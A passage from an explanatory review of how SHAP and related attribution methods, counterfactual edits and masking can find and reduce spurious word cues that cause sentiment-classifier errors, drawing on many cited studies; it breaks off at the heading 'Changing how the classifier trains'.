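Checking a long list of suspect words by reading is slow. Wang and Culotta labeled a small set of words by hand as spurious or genuine, then trained a simple classifier to sort the rest, using features from pairs of similar sentences. They also tested whether a classifier trained on film reviews could sort words from book reviews.

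### What have recent studies examined?

Researchers often analyse errors and compute SHAP scores in the same paper without connecting the two. Shanto and colleagues, for example, sorted misclassified film reviews by type of error but used SHAP only to show that words such as "excellent" and "boring" affected predictions.

The Bengali study has the same gap, because Rahman and colleagues ran SHAP on the first 100 test texts instead of on the 124 errors. At an error rate of 2.8%, only about three of those 100 would be misclassified. The negation "-ni", as in "jaay ni" ("didn't go well"), scored highest, averaging 0.761. The researchers suggest that the classifier applies patterns like this too confidently when the context should override them. That may be true, but scores from mostly correct predictions can't establish it. A more direct check would be whether the classifier labels neutral texts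 with "-ni" as negative more often than neutral texts without it.

The sample was limited because of the computation required, although 100 texts took only 26 seconds. At that speed, all 124 errors would have taken about half a minute and the whole test set about 20 minutes.

Their data are also synthetic, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to the text generator. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), which studies Bengali hate speech rather than sentiment, discusses this problem. It found similar words with SHAP, another attribution method and simple word counts, but applied all three to the same synthetic texts. It warns that some of these words may be predictive partly because GPT-4.1 describes each kind of abuse with less variety than real people do.

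In *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts*, Neumann, Lange and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise five emotions, using 2,768 texts of about 15 words each. Their SHAP graphs show the most influential words for each emotion. "Police" was a strong sign of fear, and the strongest sign of surprise was "gt", left over from the HTML code for the "greater than" symbol.

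The researchers advise readers to disregard "gt" because it is an artefact. But for someone looking for the causes of errors, it is one of the most interesting words in the graphs, because it has nothing to do with surprise and could easily mislead the model. The next step would be to count how often the model wrongly labels texts containing "gt" as "surprise".

"Police" is harder to judge. The model often predicted fear when the human label didn't include it, but 58.2% of the texts were labelled with fear, so the model may tend to predict fear whatever the words are. The fear labels are also uncertain, because when three people labelled some of the texts again, their agreement on fear was only 0.293, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graphs describe whole classes, so they don't show whether "police" caused any of the mistakes.

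Ghosh's news-bias study comes closest to the full procedure, because it compares word scores in errors with those in correct predictions. It covers 37 false positives from bias-detector and 12 from a version of RoBERTa with extra training on news text, along with 200 correct predictions from each model. In bias-detector, "illegal" had an average score of 0.3489 in sentences correctly flagged as biased and 0.1400 in those wrongly flagged. Because the word pushes predictions towards "biased" in both groups, it resembles "great" in the invented table at least as much as it resembles "Spielberg", and its scores alone don't show whether it leads to extra errors. With only 37 false positives, the average for a single word may also come from one or two sentences.

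Words had larger absolute SHAP scores on average in bias-detector's false positives than in its true positives, while the RoBERTa model had the reverse pattern. Ghosh concludes that strong but misleading cues drive bias-detector's mistakes, but sentence length could also explain the difference. If a sentence's scores add up to 0.5 and all have the same sign, they average 0.05 over 10 words and 0.02 over 25. Confidence also affects the comparison between the two models. Ghosh used SHAP to explain predicted probabilities, so a more confident prediction usually has larger scores. In false positives, the average confidence was 0.796 for bias-detector and 0.673 for the RoBERTa model.

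The study also reports that the RoBERTa model made 63% fewer false positives than bias-detector, based on rates of 5.7% and 15.6%. These rates match 12 out of 212 and 37 out of 237, which are shares of the sentences chosen for SHAP, not of all unbiased sentences. The number of false positives fell by 68%. But the RoBERTa model missed 30% of the biased sentences, compared with 20% for bias-detector, and the study doesn't analyse the words in the missed sentences.

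*Beyond Accuracy* and the phishing study by Bobe and colleagues only inspect individual examples. In the harmful-content examples from *Beyond Accuracy*, false positives had SHAP scores concentrated on single trigger words, while toxic comments that the classifier missed had weak scores spread over many words. In one spam newsletter that the phishing model accepted as legitimate, "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues suggest that software could combine SHAP scores from thousands of failures into a ranked list of features, but they did their own analysis by hand.

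In *Explainable AI for Sentiment Analysis of Human Metapneumovirus (HMPV) Using XLNet*, Apu, Islam and Aurpa (2025) also relied mainly on examples. They trained XLNet, another transformer, on YouTube comments about a respiratory virus.

| Study | Task | Texts explained with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Bengali sentiment | First 100 test texts, mostly correct predictions |
| Neumann and colleagues | Emotions in short texts | Summaries for each emotion, not errors |
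| Apu and colleagues | Sentiment of YouTube comments | Mostly individual examples |
| Ghosh | News bias, not sentiment | 49 false positives and 400 correct predictions from two models |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Harmful comments, not sentiment | Examples chosen partly by confidence |
| Bobe and colleagues | Phishing emails, not sentiment | Examples chosen by hand |

### Striking examples and unexpected words

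Hand-picked examples can help form a hypothesis, but they can't show how common a pattern is. If a developer picks five of 118 false positives because one word stands out in each, they will suggest that single words cause the errors. A random sample of 50 gives a fairer picture. If one word dominates in 15 of them, the share among all such errors is probably between about 17% and 43%.

*Beyond Accuracy* selected examples by confidence to avoid borderline cases. This is sensible for finding systematic mistakes, but it can also select more mislabeled examples, because a good classifier will often be confident when it is right and the label is wrong.

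Unexpected words can contribute to correct predictions as well as wrong ones, but they are especially tempting to blame for errors. For example, Apu and colleagues found that "falling" and "america" pushed comments towards "positive", which looks like a coincidence in the training data. Familiar words such as "great" can also cause errors and are easier to overlook.

Blaming particular words for errors is even less certain in this study because its labels came from VADER, a program that scores sentiment with a word list and a set of rules. An "error" here is a disagreement with VADER, and in some cases the transformer's label may be the better one.

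Sorting the errors by true and predicted label narrows down which ones "falling" and "america" could explain. The study reports 93.5% accuracy, but its table of predictions contains 191 errors in 1,952 comments, an accuracy of 90.2%. The most common error, with 56 cases, was classifying a positive comment as negative. If the two words push predictions towards "positive", they can't account for those cases. They could have contributed to the 58 negative or neutral comments that the model classified as positive, so a search for their effects should start there.

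## Does SHAP find the words the model relied on?

SHAP usually finds a word that has a large effect on the prediction by itself. It is less dependable when the classifier relies on several words together, and it can miss a cue that isn't a word. Part of the evidence is indirect, because the clearest test on text was of LIME, a method closely related to SHAP.

Checking an attribution is hard because nobody knows which words a trained network uses, and different methods can disagree completely. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) ran four methods on the same sentence and the same BERT classifier. "Eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected the classifier of favouring certain names couldn't have confirmed it or ruled it out from these scores.

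### Planting a known answer

Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on artificial tokens, so they knew which tokens a faithful method should rank highest. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a shortcut, meaning a simple rule that links certain tokens to a label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and label each copy by the rule, whatever its original sentiment. Add the copies to the training data, and build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
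3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of the test texts with each attribution method.
6. Count how many planted tokens reach the top of each ranking.

They used three kinds of shortcut, built from made-up tokens that never occur in the original texts.

| Shortcut | Rule |
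|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label |

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts that span several words. Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review once it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

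The check in step 4 compares the two models on texts that contain the shortcut. The BERT models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data got 50%, chance level, so the other words in the texts don't predict the label. The mixed-data models must therefore be using the planted tokens. They can also still classify real reviews. On the ordinary SST-2 test set, they lost an average of only 0.6 points from an accuracy of 93.1%.

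The main measure is precision at k, the share of a method's k highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, averaged over the test texts. Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, so it is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. In a sentence of about 20 tokens, a random ranking would score roughly 0.05 or 0.10. These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
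|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 100 masked texts | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients (logits, mask-token baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs, much as KernelSHAP does. The gradient-based methods measure how the output reacts to small changes in a token's vector, without hiding words. The gradient norm is the size of this reaction, gradient times input multiplies the reaction by the vector, and integrated gradients averages the reaction along a path from a neutral baseline to the real text.

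LIME found the single token almost every time but was less accurate on pairs. Its precision for the ordered pair was 0.77, which means that it ranked both tokens in its top two in at least 54% and at most 77% of the sentences. In the longer IMDB reviews, its precision was 0.99 for the single token, 0.77 for the token in context and 0.71 for the ordered pair.

### What the test implies for SHAP

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested was LIME. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a regression to masked versions of a text, and they differ mainly in how they weight those versions. LIME gives the most weight to versions that resemble the original, while KernelSHAP gives the most to those with almost all or almost none of their words visible.

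In principle, exact SHAP values should do well on planted pairs. If a pair adds 8.0 to the logit, each token gets 4.0, which outranks a word such as "superb" with a score of 3.0. But LIME should also treat the two tokens of such a pair alike, and it still missed at least one of them in many sentences. Its precision on the ordered pair was 0.77 with both 1,000 and 3,000 masked texts, so the remaining errors may well come from the way BERT reacts to texts with gaps rather than from too few samples.

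The effect of changing the placeholder supports this explanation. LIME's precision on the token in context was 0.88 when it replaced hidden words with BERT's unknown-word token, but only 0.62 when it used the mask token. The researchers suspect this is because fine-tuning trains the unknown-word token but not the mask token. SHAP normally uses the mask token too, so its precision may suffer for the same reason.

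Even if SHAP ranked both tokens first, you couldn't tell the rule from the scores, because the two tokens could get equal scores whether or not their order matters.

The gradient norm's near-perfect results make it a useful second check for BERT, but it is always positive, so it doesn't show which label a word supports. How well it works also depends on the network. On an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence, its precision for SST-2 was 0.95 for the single token but only about 0.50 for the pairs. All these figures come from one trained model and one run per condition.

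The test was also easier than finding natural cues. A planted token decides the label every time, while a natural cue such as "Spielberg" is only usually right and competes with real opinion words. A method that finds planted tokens may therefore still miss natural cues, though one that misses planted tokens will probably miss subtler cues too.

### How does SHAP do on real reviews?

*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favourable results for SHAP. The team fine-tuned or downloaded classifiers based on GPT-2 and Llama 2, which process text from left to right. They scored whole sentences in IMDB reviews and single words in SST-2.

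To compare methods, they started with a fully masked text, revealed its parts in order of score, and tracked the probability of the correct label. When the highest-scoring parts are revealed first, a good method makes the probability rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. When the lowest-scoring parts are revealed first, a good method keeps the probability low for longer, so a smaller area is better. The second test is particularly relevant to errors because it checks whether a method can find the parts that push against the correct label.

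| Method | IMDB, high first | SST-2, high first | IMDB, low first | SST-2, low first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.863 | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.815 | 0.582 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.916 | 0.863 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.688 | 0.533 |

KernelSHAP beat these methods on both sentiment datasets, though its lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 was small. It did less well elsewhere. In sorting news stories by topic, the last layer's attention weights gave a better high-first result (0.855 against 0.778). Kariyappa and colleagues developed a method that gets extra coalitions from a GPT-style model's intermediate predictions, and it beat KernelSHAP on every dataset.

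The comparison gives SHAP an advantage because it judges a ranking by the classifier's output on masked texts. SHAP computes its scores from outputs of this kind, while the gradient methods don't use them. The result shows that KernelSHAP predicts fairly well how revealing text affects the classifier's output, which is part of what a developer wants to know.

The researchers also show two negative IMDB reviews that GPT-2 labelled positive. KernelSHAP's scores matched the sentiment of the individual sentences. It marked the complaints as evidence against the positive prediction, which could alert a reader to the mistake. Two attention-based methods marked no sentence as opposing the prediction, and the gradient-based methods got many of the signs wrong. KernelSHAP's result is encouraging, but this match is evidence that its explanations are plausible to a reader, not that they are faithful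 to how the model made its prediction.

Scoring sentences also makes the calculation much easier. A review with eight sentences has only 256 coalitions, so exact SHAP values take about four seconds with a classifier that handles 60 texts a second. A developer could use this to find the sentence behind an error before looking for a word inside it.

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, applied the partition method to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. In their example sentences, SHAP tended to give credit to neutral words next to opinion words, and sometimes to punctuation. Masking one word at a time highlighted neutral words and punctuation even more often. RoBERTa may actually rely on the neighbouring words, but the partition method also produces this pattern when it runs out of model evaluations and splits a group's credit evenly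 among its words.

Geng and colleagues ranked words by their SHAP scores to build sentiment word lists, and asked people whether the words fitted. Among frequent words, people accepted about 35% of those from RoBERTa and DistilBERT, compared with 64% of those from a simple network that ignored word order. The researchers wanted lists that describe how people express sentiment, so they deliberately did not measure faithfulness, which is whether the models relied on the words SHAP ranked highly. The transformers may still have relied on the words that people rejected.

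### Does it help if two methods agree?

Comparing SHAP's top-ranked words with another method's is not a very reliable way to check whether SHAP found the words the model relied on, whether the two methods agree or disagree.

Kancharla compared SHAP with integrated gradients on DistilBERT and found SHAP noisier and less stable. This is weak evidence against SHAP because the comparison was by inspection and the instability may have come from the SHAP setup, which used reshaped inputs to get around practical problems.

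Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared the same two methods on a BERT model for detecting signs of dementia in transcripts of people describing a picture. Of the 20 tokens that integrated gradients scored as the strongest evidence for or against dementia, the partition method gave 11 the same average direction. About 10 would match by chance, so agreement on direction was barely better than chance, although both methods highlighted similar kinds of word, such as objects in the picture and conversational words like "well".

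The disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong. The integrated-gradients scores were averages over five training runs, while SHAP explained the model from only one run. The score for "cookies" averaged 0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.191 across runs, so its sign could easily change from one model to the next. Integrated gradients also failed a test of its scores on this model. When the researchers restored the masked tokens that it had marked as evidence for dementia, the predicted probability of dementia fell on average.

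Agreement can be just as misleading. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran SST-2 sentences through GPT-2 Small. They scored the model's internal features rather than words. These features are patterns of activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had separated out from one layer. They trained a small sentiment classifier on the features and explained its output with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. They then changed each feature and measured how this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

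The three attribution methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and −0.16 with their direction, the latter not significantly different from zero. The methods agreed with each other much more than any of them agreed with the experiment. Part of the gap may come from the design, because SHAP explained the small classifier while the experiment measured GPT-2 itself. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned end to end doesn't have this mismatch, but agreement between methods still doesn't show that they are right, because methods with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

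### Can SHAP expose a cue that nobody suspects?

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted, but a developer looking through errors usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that knowing what to look for makes a large difference.

The researchers used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model spurious if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the linked class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then mapped the important parts of images with four gradient-based attribution methods, which did not include SHAP.

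When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew to look for it, the maps from spurious models usually highlighted it, but maps from normal models often did too. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared plain gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Normal models scored 0.76 and spurious models 0.71, so the maps were slightly closer to the ideal when the model did not depend on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, even for someone who knew about it.

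A study tested whether 200 participants could use the explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some of them had heard that it might rely on an irrelevant cue. For models that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible cues. The maps made people a little warier, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had heard about possible cues and used a method that measures a model's dependence on concepts named in advance.

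Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the information even if people can't see it. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. Given integrated gradients maps from models it had not seen, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the easier dataset, the classifier succeeded even with pictures that had no cue in them and belonged to an unrelated class.

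They also criticised the similarity score that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a toy test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 against the ideal map. But their reply is only partial, because they trained their detector on 140 models already sorted into spurious and normal, while a developer has one classifier and doesn't know which group it belongs to.

Both studies used images and neither used SHAP, so their figures don't transfer to sentiment classifiers. Text makes the task easier in some ways. A highlighted word is easier to name than a patch of an X-ray, and a developer who starts from errors probably has texts that contain the cue, if the cue caused some of those errors. False alarms are still possible, because most words have at least a small effect on a transformer's output and an estimate can exaggerate that effect.

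The user study probably applies to text better than the similarity scores do, since people reading word scores also have to decide which of many highlights is suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to confirm a specific suspicion, by taking inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class it is supposed to favour. For text, that means collecting reviews that contain the suspect word and computing SHAP values for the label it seems to support.

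### Can different classifiers get the same scores?

Even an exact SHAP value may not give developers the information they want. For example, two invented classifiers could both give the review "not good" a logit of −1.5. Classifier A, from the earlier example, learned an interaction between the words, while Classifier B only adds up a separate effect for each word.

| Visible words | Classifier A | Classifier B |
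|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| good | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| not good | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **SHAP values** | **not −2.0, good +0.5** | **not −2.0, good +0.5** |

The SHAP values are identical for both classifiers, but hiding "good" in the full review raises classifier A's logit by 1.0 and lowers classifier B's by 0.5. A reader therefore can't tell from these values whether hiding the word will raise or lower the logit.

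Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that satisfy local accuracy and additivity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the user wants to infer how the output would change if the input changed. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the scores can do no better than guess in the worst case.

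The scores can still be useful for some models. If a developer knew that a classifier just added up separate word effects, as classifier B does, the SHAP values would give the exact effect of hiding each word. The theorem applies because nobody can assume this about a transformer. The theorem also limits only what a developer can conclude from the scores alone, so running the classifier on changed inputs avoids the problem.

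A word's SHAP score doesn't show what would happen if that word were replaced with another. SHAP compares "Spielberg" with a placeholder and never tries another director. Suppose one classifier has learned to favour Spielberg and another favours any surname by the same amount. They could give the same output for every masked version of a review, and therefore the same SHAP values, but changing "Spielberg" to "Kubrick" would affect only the first. A high score for the name doesn't show which classifier the developer has.

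### Which cues should a developer expect to see?

SHAP works best when a single word has a strong effect in most contexts. LIME's results with the single planted token suggest that methods of this kind seldom miss such a word, and SHAP also gives the direction of its effect. The developer still has to work out which property of the word matters, such as its sense or the fact that it is a name.

If the estimate is good, SHAP should give both words in a pair noticeable scores, but it won't show that they work together. Longer phrases such as "3 out of 10" are harder to spot, because each word gets a smaller share of the effect. When several neighbouring words have similar moderate scores, it helps to treat the phrase as one player and run SHAP again, so that the phrase gets the whole effect.

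SHAP can't give a useful score to a cue that isn't tied to particular words. Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. If a placeholder replaces each hidden token, every masked version of a review has the same length, so a fixed effect of length goes into the base value and no word gets any of it. If the software deletes hidden tokens instead, each word gets a small share of the effect. An unusual base value may be the only sign of such a cue.

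Missing words cause a similar problem. A classifier might treat the absence of "but" as a sign of praise, but SHAP has no score for a word that isn't in the review. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a comparable weakness when they tested SHAP on GPT-2's internal features. They added a clause expressing sentiment to 100 sentences and removed the only sentiment word from another 100, then checked whether SHAP scored the features that had changed above those that had not. SHAP's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for removed sentiment. The researchers suggest that a deletion affects many features, but changes each too little for it to stand out.

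## How can a suspect word be tested and its influence reduced?

A developer can test whether a suspect word causes errors by replacing it. If this corrects the wrong labels, and replacing other words in the same texts doesn't, the word was a cause. Other tests can show how the classifier interprets the word and where it may have learned that interpretation.

### Replacing or deleting the word

The developer edits only the suspect word in each misclassified text and runs the classifier again. Ideally the human label still applies after the edit, so the developer can check the new prediction against it. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name keeps the label valid, but deleting "unpredictable" from "steering feels unpredictable" removes the complaint that the label was based on.

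Deletion can also damage the sentence. Without "amazing", "such an amazing cast" becomes "such an cast", and the classifier may react to the broken grammar. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, describe the same problem with prompts for large language models, where leaving words out can make the answers erratic. They instead replace the word with a neutral one that GPT-4o mini chooses to fit the sentence, or with an antonym from a lexical database. They admit that neutrality is hard to define. An antonym is easier to choose, but in a sentiment test it will often reverse the human label.

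The replacement word also influences the prediction. If "erratic" replaces "unpredictable" and the label changes, the reason may be that "erratic" is a strong negative cue. Trying several replacements reduces this problem.

The test also needs a control, because some misclassified texts are so close to the decision boundary that almost any edit will correct a few of them. The developer can replace a different word in the same texts and compare the number of corrections.

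Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of test. GPT-4o edits a text as little as possible to remove a pattern, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still fits. The pattern counts as a cause if the edits lower the average probability of the label it suggests both significantly and by more than a set minimum. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the text's label.

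None of the 13 word features from SST-2 and IMDB passed, and the edits lowered the average probability by only about 0.003 on SST-2 and 0.007 on IMDB. BERT may still use these words, however. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express the sentiment. An edit that preserves the label will therefore tend to leave similar evidence, for example by changing "wonderful" to "superb". A change in the logit can also have little effect on a probability near 0 or 1. The result comes from a single training run.

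### Keeping the word and changing its sense

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in as few words as possible but have different human labels. To test an ambiguous cue, the developer keeps the cue in both texts but changes its meaning.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked online workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. One review called the world of Atlantis "fantastic", and a worker changed this to "is supposed to be fantastic". If a classifier labels both versions positive, it isn't accounting for the changed context of "fantastic". The pair doesn't show whether the classifier gives "fantastic" too much weight or "supposed" too little.

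Trained on 1,707 original reviews, BERT classified 87.4% of the original test reviews correctly and 82.2% of the revised ones. The accuracy of a linear classifier based on word counts fell from 80.0% to 51.0%. BERT followed the edits better, but many of them changed the opinion words themselves, which made them easier than a pair that keeps the cue.

### Neutral sentences and training labels

Inserting a suspect word into neutral sentences shows which way it pushes the output when there is little other evidence. The developer should measure the change in the logit, because a classifier with only two labels has no neutral label. Inserting an ordinary word in the same place provides a control. The test doesn't show how much the suspect word matters in a long review with many other cues.

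The last test is to count the labels of the training texts that contain the word. If the labels are unbalanced, the classifier could have learned to associate the word with the more common label, which can explain why a word with no obvious sentiment is a suspect. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) describes a sentiment model, trained on video clips as well as text, that made an error because of the word "its", even though the speaker also said "bad" and "diabolical". The study attributes the error to unbalanced training labels. Kaushik and colleagues also found that "its" correlated with positive IMDB reviews.

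But an imbalance doesn't prove that the classifier uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava examined ten patterns in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. Their edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both models were trained on the same data. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model relied on it.

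### The tests on one error

The car review "steering feels unpredictable" can illustrate all four tests. In the earlier example, a classifier trained on film reviews gave it a logit of 1.0 and labelled it positive, and "unpredictable" had a SHAP value of +1.5. Those numbers and the logits for the new sentences are invented.

| Test | Text | Human label | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | steering feels unpredictable | negative | 1.0 |
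| Hide the word | steering feels (placeholder) | unclear | −0.2 |
| Replace the word | steering feels erratic | negative | −1.6 |
| Control edit | handling feels unpredictable | negative | 0.9 |
| Minimal pair | plot feels unpredictable | positive | 2.1 |
| Neutral sentence | it has a diesel engine | neutral | −0.1 |
| Insert the word | it has an unpredictable diesel engine | negative | 1.3 |

Hiding or replacing "unpredictable" corrects the label, while replacing "steering" with "handling" doesn't. In the minimal pair, the logit is 1.1 lower for steering than for a plot, so the noun affects the classifier's output, but not enough for "unpredictable" to count as a complaint. Inserting "unpredictable" into a sentence where it is a criticism raises the logit by 1.4.

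Suppose "unpredictable" appears in 100 training reviews, all of films, and 90 are positive. Then z = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8, so the classifier could easily have learned to treat the word as praise.

The result from one sentence could still be a coincidence. If the developer collects 40 misclassified car reviews containing the word, and replacing it corrects 26 while the control edit corrects 5, the word is a confirmed cause of many of these errors. The other 14 probably have a different cause, or contain a second cue that can mislead the classifier by itself.

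### Detecting cues without SHAP

A developer can also look for unreliable cues without computing SHAP values. The classifier that Wang and Culotta trained to sort spurious words from genuine ones relies on pairs of similar sentences. For each sentence containing a word, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context without that word. They then averaged the difference between the two sentences' labels, which were +1 or −1:

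effect(word) = average of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

In the pairs quoted earlier, "refreshing" contributes 1 − (−1) = 2 and "spielberg" contributes 0. A poor match can make this difference meaningless, so the word classifier also uses the similarity of the matches and the word's original weight.

With 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, the method reached an AUROC of 0.776 on words from film reviews and 0.657 on words from Kindle reviews, where 0.5 is chance. Training on words from one domain and testing on the other gave 0.741 for films and 0.699 for Kindle, so a developer may be able to reuse the labels. Many mistakes involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

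Chew and colleagues score words by how their vectors move during fine-tuning. They take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, feed each neighbour to a sentiment classifier, and average the change in the probability of "positive". After training on their filtered Amazon reviews, "movie" scored 67.4 percentage points and "film" scored 0.03. After training on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 0.09.

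The method was less precise with natural cues. Human annotators judged 6 of the 10 highest-scoring SST-2 words and about half of the top 50 to be spurious. Their list included "not", which a sentiment classifier needs. The method also scores words without context, so a high score is only a reason to run the tests above.

### Masking the word

The simplest repair is to mask the word in the training texts, retrain the classifier and mask it in new texts too. This removes both the misleading and the helpful uses of the word. When Wang and Culotta removed likely spurious words from their linear classifier, its AUROC rose by up to 0.20 on film sentences and 0.30 on Kindle sentences in which those words were misleading. It fell by about 0.20 on sentences in which the words had helped. These sentences were more common, so overall performance declined.

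Suppose, for example, that masking "Spielberg" cuts the errors in 80 negative reviews from 24 to 10 but raises those in 920 positive reviews from 18 to 41. Total errors rise from 42 to 51, but a company might still accept the change if it most needs to find complaints.

A retrained classifier can also end up relying on other words. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied gender rather than sentiment. The researchers tried to remove clues to an applicant's gender from 8,992 letters to a medical training programme. With names hidden but pronouns left in, DistilBERT identified the gender 99.9% of the time. After they replaced male terms with female ones, changing every "he" to "she", and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 63.3%.

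They used SHAP to find the remaining cues. "Humanitarian" and "delightful" pointed to women, and "military" and "humble" to men. For each gender, they masked the ten highest-ranked nouns, verbs and adjectives, then retrained again.

| Model | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy after masking | Average recall before | Average recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.560 |
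| RoBERTa | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.550 | 0.570 |
| Llama 2 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.563 | 0.500 |

Average recall is a better guide than accuracy here because 69% of the letters were about men. It averages the share of letters about women and the share of letters about men that the model gets right, so guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, DistilBERT kept about four fifths of its advantage over guessing, and RoBERTa's advantage grew slightly. With about 900 test letters, changes this small may be due to chance.

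After masking, Llama 2's scores are what a model would get by labelling every letter male. Its apparent complete loss of the signal may therefore reflect a failed training run more than successful masking, especially as almost the same thing happened when the researchers chose the words by frequency instead of SHAP. The SHAP list reduced performance more than the frequency list did in DistilBERT, but less in RoBERTa.

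The signal persisted, which suggests that many weak cues can replace a few strong ones. Masking also removed descriptions of applicants' qualities and left some sentences ungrammatical, and the researchers consider the masked letters more suitable for machines than for human readers.

### Editing the training texts

Adding edited texts can weaken a spurious correlation without hiding any words. Suppose "romantic" appears in 80 positive and 20 negative training reviews. An editor reverses the sentiment of all 100 but leaves "romantic" in place, because it doesn't determine the sentiment. The edited reviews are 20 positive and 80 negative, so the combined set has 100 of each and the word no longer predicts the label.

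Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on such a mixture and compared it with BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. They also tested both models on other kinds of text.

| Test data | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 original and 1,700 revised |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDB reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised IMDB reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
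| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gain of 9 points on revised reviews probably overstates the benefit, because BERT may have learned the editors' habits. It correctly distinguished original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time. The gains of 3.6 to 5.1 points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence of the benefit. Accuracy on original reviews fell only slightly, and when the researchers added the revised reviews to 19,000 originals, it stayed at 93.2%.

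Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and earned $0.65 for it. Wang and Culotta automated the revision in 2021 with a method that, as *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes it, finds the words that determine the sentiment and replaces them with antonyms. This is cheaper, but it works poorly for "unpredictable", which can be positive or negative depending on the noun it describes. To address that error, the developer would need to pair car reviews that use the word as a complaint with film reviews that use it as praise. The developer should keep some of these pairs out of training for testing, because a classifier could learn the edited sentences without learning the distinction.

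### Changing how the classifier trains

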